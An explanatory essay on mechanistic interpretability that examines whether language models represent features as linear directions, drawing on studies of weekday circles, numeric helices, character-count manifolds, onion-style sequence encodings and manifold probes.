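The idea grew out of work on vectors for single words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in some networks the step from "man" to "woman" was nearly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". If "man" is (1, 0), "woman" is (1, 1) and "king" is (3, 0), then king − man + woman gives (3, 1), and the word whose vector is closest in direction to (3, 1) should be "queen".

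Such analogies are unreliable. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test but under 30% on a larger one. Lee and colleagues report that language models are also inconsistent, with a nearly linear relation between countries and their capitals but not between companies and their chief executives, apparently because a company and its chief executive seldom appear together in the training text.

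Elhage and colleagues' 2022 paper on toy models popularized the hypothesis for neural networks in general. Lewis Smith pointed out in 2024 that it could mean either that every feature a network uses is a direction (the strong form) or that some are (the weak form). A single counterexample refutes the strong form but not the weak one.

The strong form also combines the idea that each feature varies along a line with the idea that a state is a sum of the few features present. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. A feature could lie on a curve and still add to the others.

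### Seven days on a circle

A single direction suits a quantity that varies in strength. If a direction encodes how positive a film review is, a point twice as far along it can mean twice as positive. The day of the week doesn't vary in strength, and it has no first or last value. If Monday to Sunday take the values 0 to 6 on a line, Sunday is six steps from Monday, even though Monday comes the day after. Changing the spacing doesn't help, because as long as the days stay in order, the distance from Sunday back to Monday is the sum of all the other steps.

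On a circle, all seven steps can be equal. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and put day k at an angle of k × 360°/7, or about k × 51.4°:

| Day | Position |
|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) |

Neighbouring days, including Sunday and Monday, are now 0.87 apart, and days separated by three steps are 1.95 apart. Counting forward is a rotation. Friday is at 205.7°, and counting four more days adds another 205.7° to give 411.4°. That is one full turn plus 51.4°, which is the position of Tuesday.

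The plane can represent only one day at a time. Monday plus Wednesday is (0.78, 0.97), which points towards Tuesday with a length of 1.25. To represent both days, a network would need a second plane or a separate token for each day. Seven perpendicular directions, one for each day, would allow any combination, but every pair of days would be equally far apart, so the geometry would not show that Tuesday follows Monday.

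### Circles in language models

Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They excluded planes that merely combine two independent features, such as a place's latitude and longitude, and planes that hold alternatives that never occur together, such as dog breeds, each with its own direction. A circle qualifies because its two coordinates constrain each other and are usually both nonzero.

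An autoencoder should need several latents with similar directions to cover a curve. The researchers therefore took autoencoders for two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped latents with similar directions, and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. The groups that reconstructed these circles ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 on a measure of how hard a group is to split. In Mistral 7B, the days and months also formed circles.

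To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 day problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the state at the day's token to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole state. GPT-2 had the circles too, but it solved only 8 day problems and 10 month problems, roughly as many as it would by guessing.

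A model may also solve these problems without rotating anything. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. They used distributed alignment search to find the subspace that carried the sum, and copied its contents from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. The model then gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, sometimes with 100 added (114 instead of 14), and it never named a month. The sum was present by layer 18, but a circle of answer months appeared only at layers 22 to 25.

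Both findings can be right. Moving August to another point on the circle would change the number the model derives from it, even if the model uses the circle only to identify the month. Engels and colleagues' experiment shows that the position on the circle matters, but not that the model computes by rotating that position.

It is also unclear whether the points between the days represent intermediate times. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the state by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did.

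They then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the representation of Wednesday halfway to that of a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not in the positions between days on the circle.

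When a sentence was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the state also stayed near the line from the centre to one of the days, rather than between the two. When the sentence favoured neither day, the state was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day firmly. The angle therefore seems to show which day the model favours, and the distance from the centre how firmly. By contrast, in Shai and colleagues' small transformers, points between the corners of the belief triangles represented mixed beliefs.

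When Gupta and colleagues moved the state around the circle at an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Part of this pattern came from the model's scores for the names of the days, which are separate words. There are also only seven days, so the result may not carry over to colours or lengths.

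### Spirals for numbers

Numbers grow without repeating, but their last digits repeat every ten. A spiral can represent both facts. Put the number a at

(a/10, cos(36° × a), sin(36° × a))

so that it climbs steadily and completes a turn every ten numbers. The numbers 3 and 13 are then directly above one another, at a distance of 1, while 3 and 8 are on opposite sides and 2.06 apart.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a richer version of the spiral to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. It describes each number with nine values: one for its position along a line, and two for its position on each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To test it on sums of two numbers below 100, they ran the model on one sum, replaced its state for the first number with the state the spiral predicts for the first number of another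 sum, and measured how much the score for the other sum's answer rose.

In GPT-J, the score rose by up to 7.21 with the spiral and 8.34 with the complete original state. It rose by 6.13 with the nine dimensions along which the states varied most, and by only 3.09 with a smooth polynomial curve with nine terms. A spiral fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. At multiplication by 1.5, the spiral did worse than the nine dimensions of greatest variation (5.16 compared with 6.65), so numbers probably have some structure that the spiral leaves out.

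Feucht and colleagues also found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B's activations on questions about months. So the model has a circle of twelve months, but it does arithmetic with months using circles that suit decimal numbers.

### Counting characters along a line

The clearest case of a model computing with curves is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025), a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Suppose a line holds 50 characters and the text has used 42. The word "tin" still fits, but "aluminum." needs ten characters with its space, so the model should start a new line. The model receives only tokens, so it has to work out the lengths in characters.

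A linear probe could predict the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985, but the count did not lie along a line. The average states for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation. The simple spiral shows how this can happen, since a probe that measures only height recovers the number exactly but does not detect the circle.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a line would work badly. To keep 150 counts distinguishable along a line, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1, and the rescaling between layers would squeeze the long vectors together. On a curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths and still be well separated.

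The other reason is that curves make it easier for attention to compare the count with the line width. Attention compares two vectors by their inner product. If the count and the line width were single numbers, the inner product would simply multiply them. With a line width of 50, counts of 40, 45 and 55 would give 2,000, 2,250 and 2,750. The product keeps growing with the count, so it doesn't show when the line is nearly full. For two points on a circle, the inner product depends on the angle between them and is highest when the points coincide. Rotating one circle moves this peak to a few characters before the end of the line.

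Some of Haiku's attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, rotate the curve for the count so that it lines up with the curve for the width just before the limit. Together, several heads with different offsets give the number of characters left. The model then represents that number and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a weighted sum can determine whether the word fits.

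Replacing the state's component in the six-dimensional subspace with the component for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing the component made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. This evidence is better than the evidence for the weekday circle because it covers both the shape of the representation and the steps that use it.

### Positions encoded by size

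In all these cases, a variable has its own small subspace that a researcher can read or edit. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found networks where several variables share a subspace. Their recurrent networks had to repeat, in order, up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks gave each token the same direction wherever it came in the list, and encoded its position in the size of the vector.

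Suppose there are two tokens, p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1), and the network stores the second token of a list at a tenth of its normal size:

| List | State |
|---|---|
| p, p | (1.1, 0) |
| p, q | (1, 0.1) |
| q, p | (0.1, 1) |
| q, q | (0, 1.1) |

The larger number gives the first token. The network outputs that token, subtracts it, and reads the next one from what remains. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. No weighted sum can read the second token directly. The four states lie on a straight line in the order p, q, p, q for the second token, so no threshold separates p from q.

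The researchers tested three accounts by editing the networks' states to change a token. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended list:

| Edit | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% |
| The token's direction, scaled by position | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% |

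Scaled edits worked in networks of every size, including large ones that had separate subspaces, so their success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation. In the small networks, linear edits failed. Every probe designed to read the whole list at once also failed there, but probes that read and removed one token at a time succeeded.

The onion scheme needs only 30 directions in a space of 64 dimensions, while a separate direction for each combination of 30 tokens and nine positions would take 270. It suits this task unusually well because the network never has to read the fifth token before the fourth. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, but they didn't test any.

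### How much of the hypothesis survives

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a circle is linear in the relevant sense because it lies in a plane, so one weighted sum of activations gives the cosine of the angle and another gives the sine. Prieto and colleagues call such real-valued quantities value-coding features, and tested them in a network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. The network's accuracy was 94% when they kept only the directions for sines and cosines, and 3% when they removed those directions. Plotting these linear features against each other produces the circle in that network.

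In Prieto and colleagues' Wikipedia network, the circle of months came instead from words that occur together, and each month is a feature that is either present or absent. The two circles look alike, so a plot can't show whether a network represents an angle or twelve related words.

The reply is correct about what a decoder can read, but it weakens the hypothesis. Any set of points lies in some subspace, even if that subspace is the whole space, so the claim is informative only when the subspace is small. Treating sine and cosine as two features also hides how they depend on each other. Either can be 0, but they can't both be 0 for the same day of the week, and a rotation has to use both.

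Another reply is that many directions can together cover a curve. On the weekday circle, the inner product with Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the rest. A threshold of 0.8 therefore detects only Monday, and each other day can have its own detector. In Haiku, ten latents covered the curve for character counts. Each latent was active over its own range of counts, and usually two were active at once. Mixtures of neighbouring latents closely reconstructed all 150 average states.

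A description in terms of latents may be better for weekdays, because Gupta and colleagues found nothing between the days. It is clumsier for character counts, where one rotation of a curve becomes many interactions between latents, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". The two descriptions can also be useful together. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by noticing that families of latents were active over neighbouring ranges.

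Neither reply successfully defends the claim that each feature has one direction whose multiples give its strength. Linear methods still keep much of their usefulness, because a probe can find a curved variable and an autoencoder can break it into pieces. The onion representation is a more serious exception, because even a decoder given the right subspace can't read the second token with a weighted sum.

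### Several curves in one vector

The part of the hypothesis that matters most for carrying several representations at once is addition. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, defines it so that each part may be curved. A state x represents m concepts in superposition if

x = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + φₘ(zₘ) + η

Here zᵢ is the value of concept i, such as a day or a year, and φᵢ(zᵢ) is the vector for that value. The last term, η, covers everything else in the state. Different values of a concept must have different vectors, and if the vectors vary continuously with the value, they form a manifold. The usual formula for feature directions is the special case where φᵢ(zᵢ) is zᵢ times a fixed vector.

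For example, let units 1 and 2 carry the weekday circle and units 3 and 4 a circle of twelve months that starts with January at (1, 0). Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78, 0, 0) and March is (0, 0, 0.5, 0.87), so a Tuesday in March is

(0.62, 0.78, 0.5, 0.87)

Changing the month does not change the first two numbers. If both circles were continuous, the possible sums would form a doughnut-shaped surface, and each point would represent both a day and a month.

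Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's state at the last token of an addition problem was well approximated by three helices added together, one for each of the two numbers and one for their total.

Parts that are added together aren't always easy to separate. The onion state (1, 0.1) is the sum of p at full size and q at a tenth of its size, so it satisfies Modell's definition even though no weighted sum can read the second token. Engels and colleagues define the hypothesis more strictly. They require the parts to lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, which excludes the onion, and they allow only a few parts to be active at once.

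Modell's method for recovering one manifold, the Manifold Probe, needs a set of activation vectors labelled with the value z of the concept. An ordinary linear probe would try to predict z itself. This one also learns which functions of z the activations can predict:

1. Find a smooth function f₁(z) and a weighted sum of the activations that match each other as closely as possible. The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that it can't succeed by being constant.
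2. Repeat this for f₂, f₃ and so on, requiring each new function to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
3. For each function, use regression to find the direction uₖ along which the activations change as fₖ changes.
4. Add the results: φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

If every day is equally common, the method would find multiples of the cosine and sine (or a rotated pair) for the weekday circle, and the third step would find the plane. The method can ignore the other concepts if they are independent of z, because the average activation for a given z is then φ(z) plus a constant. Real data may break this assumption. For instance, musical styles change over the decades, so a manifold fitted to the release dates of songs could contain some information about style.

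Modell tried the probe on Llama 2-7b with the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. The best-predicted function was close to the year itself, but the activations also predicted several curved functions of the year. After a rotation, these functions roughly separated the decades. With 17,381 places in the United States, Modell found a surface instead of a curve. Many of the rotated functions picked out single states, so the model represents more about a place than its latitude and longitude.

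To test whether the model uses the curve that represents time, Modell added a large multiple of φ(z) for a chosen year to the state at the end of a title, then asked the model when the work came out. This made years near the target more likely. The effect was strongest at layers 8 and 14, disappeared from layer 20 onwards, and varied greatly with the target year. The experiment shows that the curve affects what the model writes, but not that the model depends on the curve's bends.

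### What it takes to test the hypothesis

According to Lee and colleagues, 447 papers used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. They argue that most of these papers rely on a weak form of the hypothesis that nobody could refute. In this form, only some features need to be directions, so a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that it wasn't one of those features. Each new model also has a new activation space, to which earlier evidence may not apply.

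Their remedy is the one they illustrate with the Othello model: fix the model, layer, feature and dataset, state how much error is acceptable, and test separately whether the network uses the feature. The weekday circle gives another example of why the choice of feature matters. For its seven points, the best linear decoder gives very different results for three descriptions of the same thing:

| What the decoder has to give | Result |
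|---|---|
| The number of the day, from 0 to 6 | Explains 66% of the variance |
| The cosine and sine of the day's angle | Explains all of it |
| The name of the day, from the highest of seven readings | Always right |

Whether the day is "linearly represented" therefore depends on which row one chooses. A linear probe reads the character count well from Haiku's activations, but the model compares counts by rotating a curve, so how a model uses a representation needs its own test.

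The weak form of the hypothesis is untestable, as critics charge, but the strong form is testable, and circular and onion representations contradict it. Narrowing the hypothesis to one feature in one layer of one model makes it testable, but researchers wanted a hypothesis that would justify using the same methods everywhere. The existing proofs don't provide that justification. Lee and colleagues point out that the main theoretical results apply only to a model's last layer, whereas probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers.
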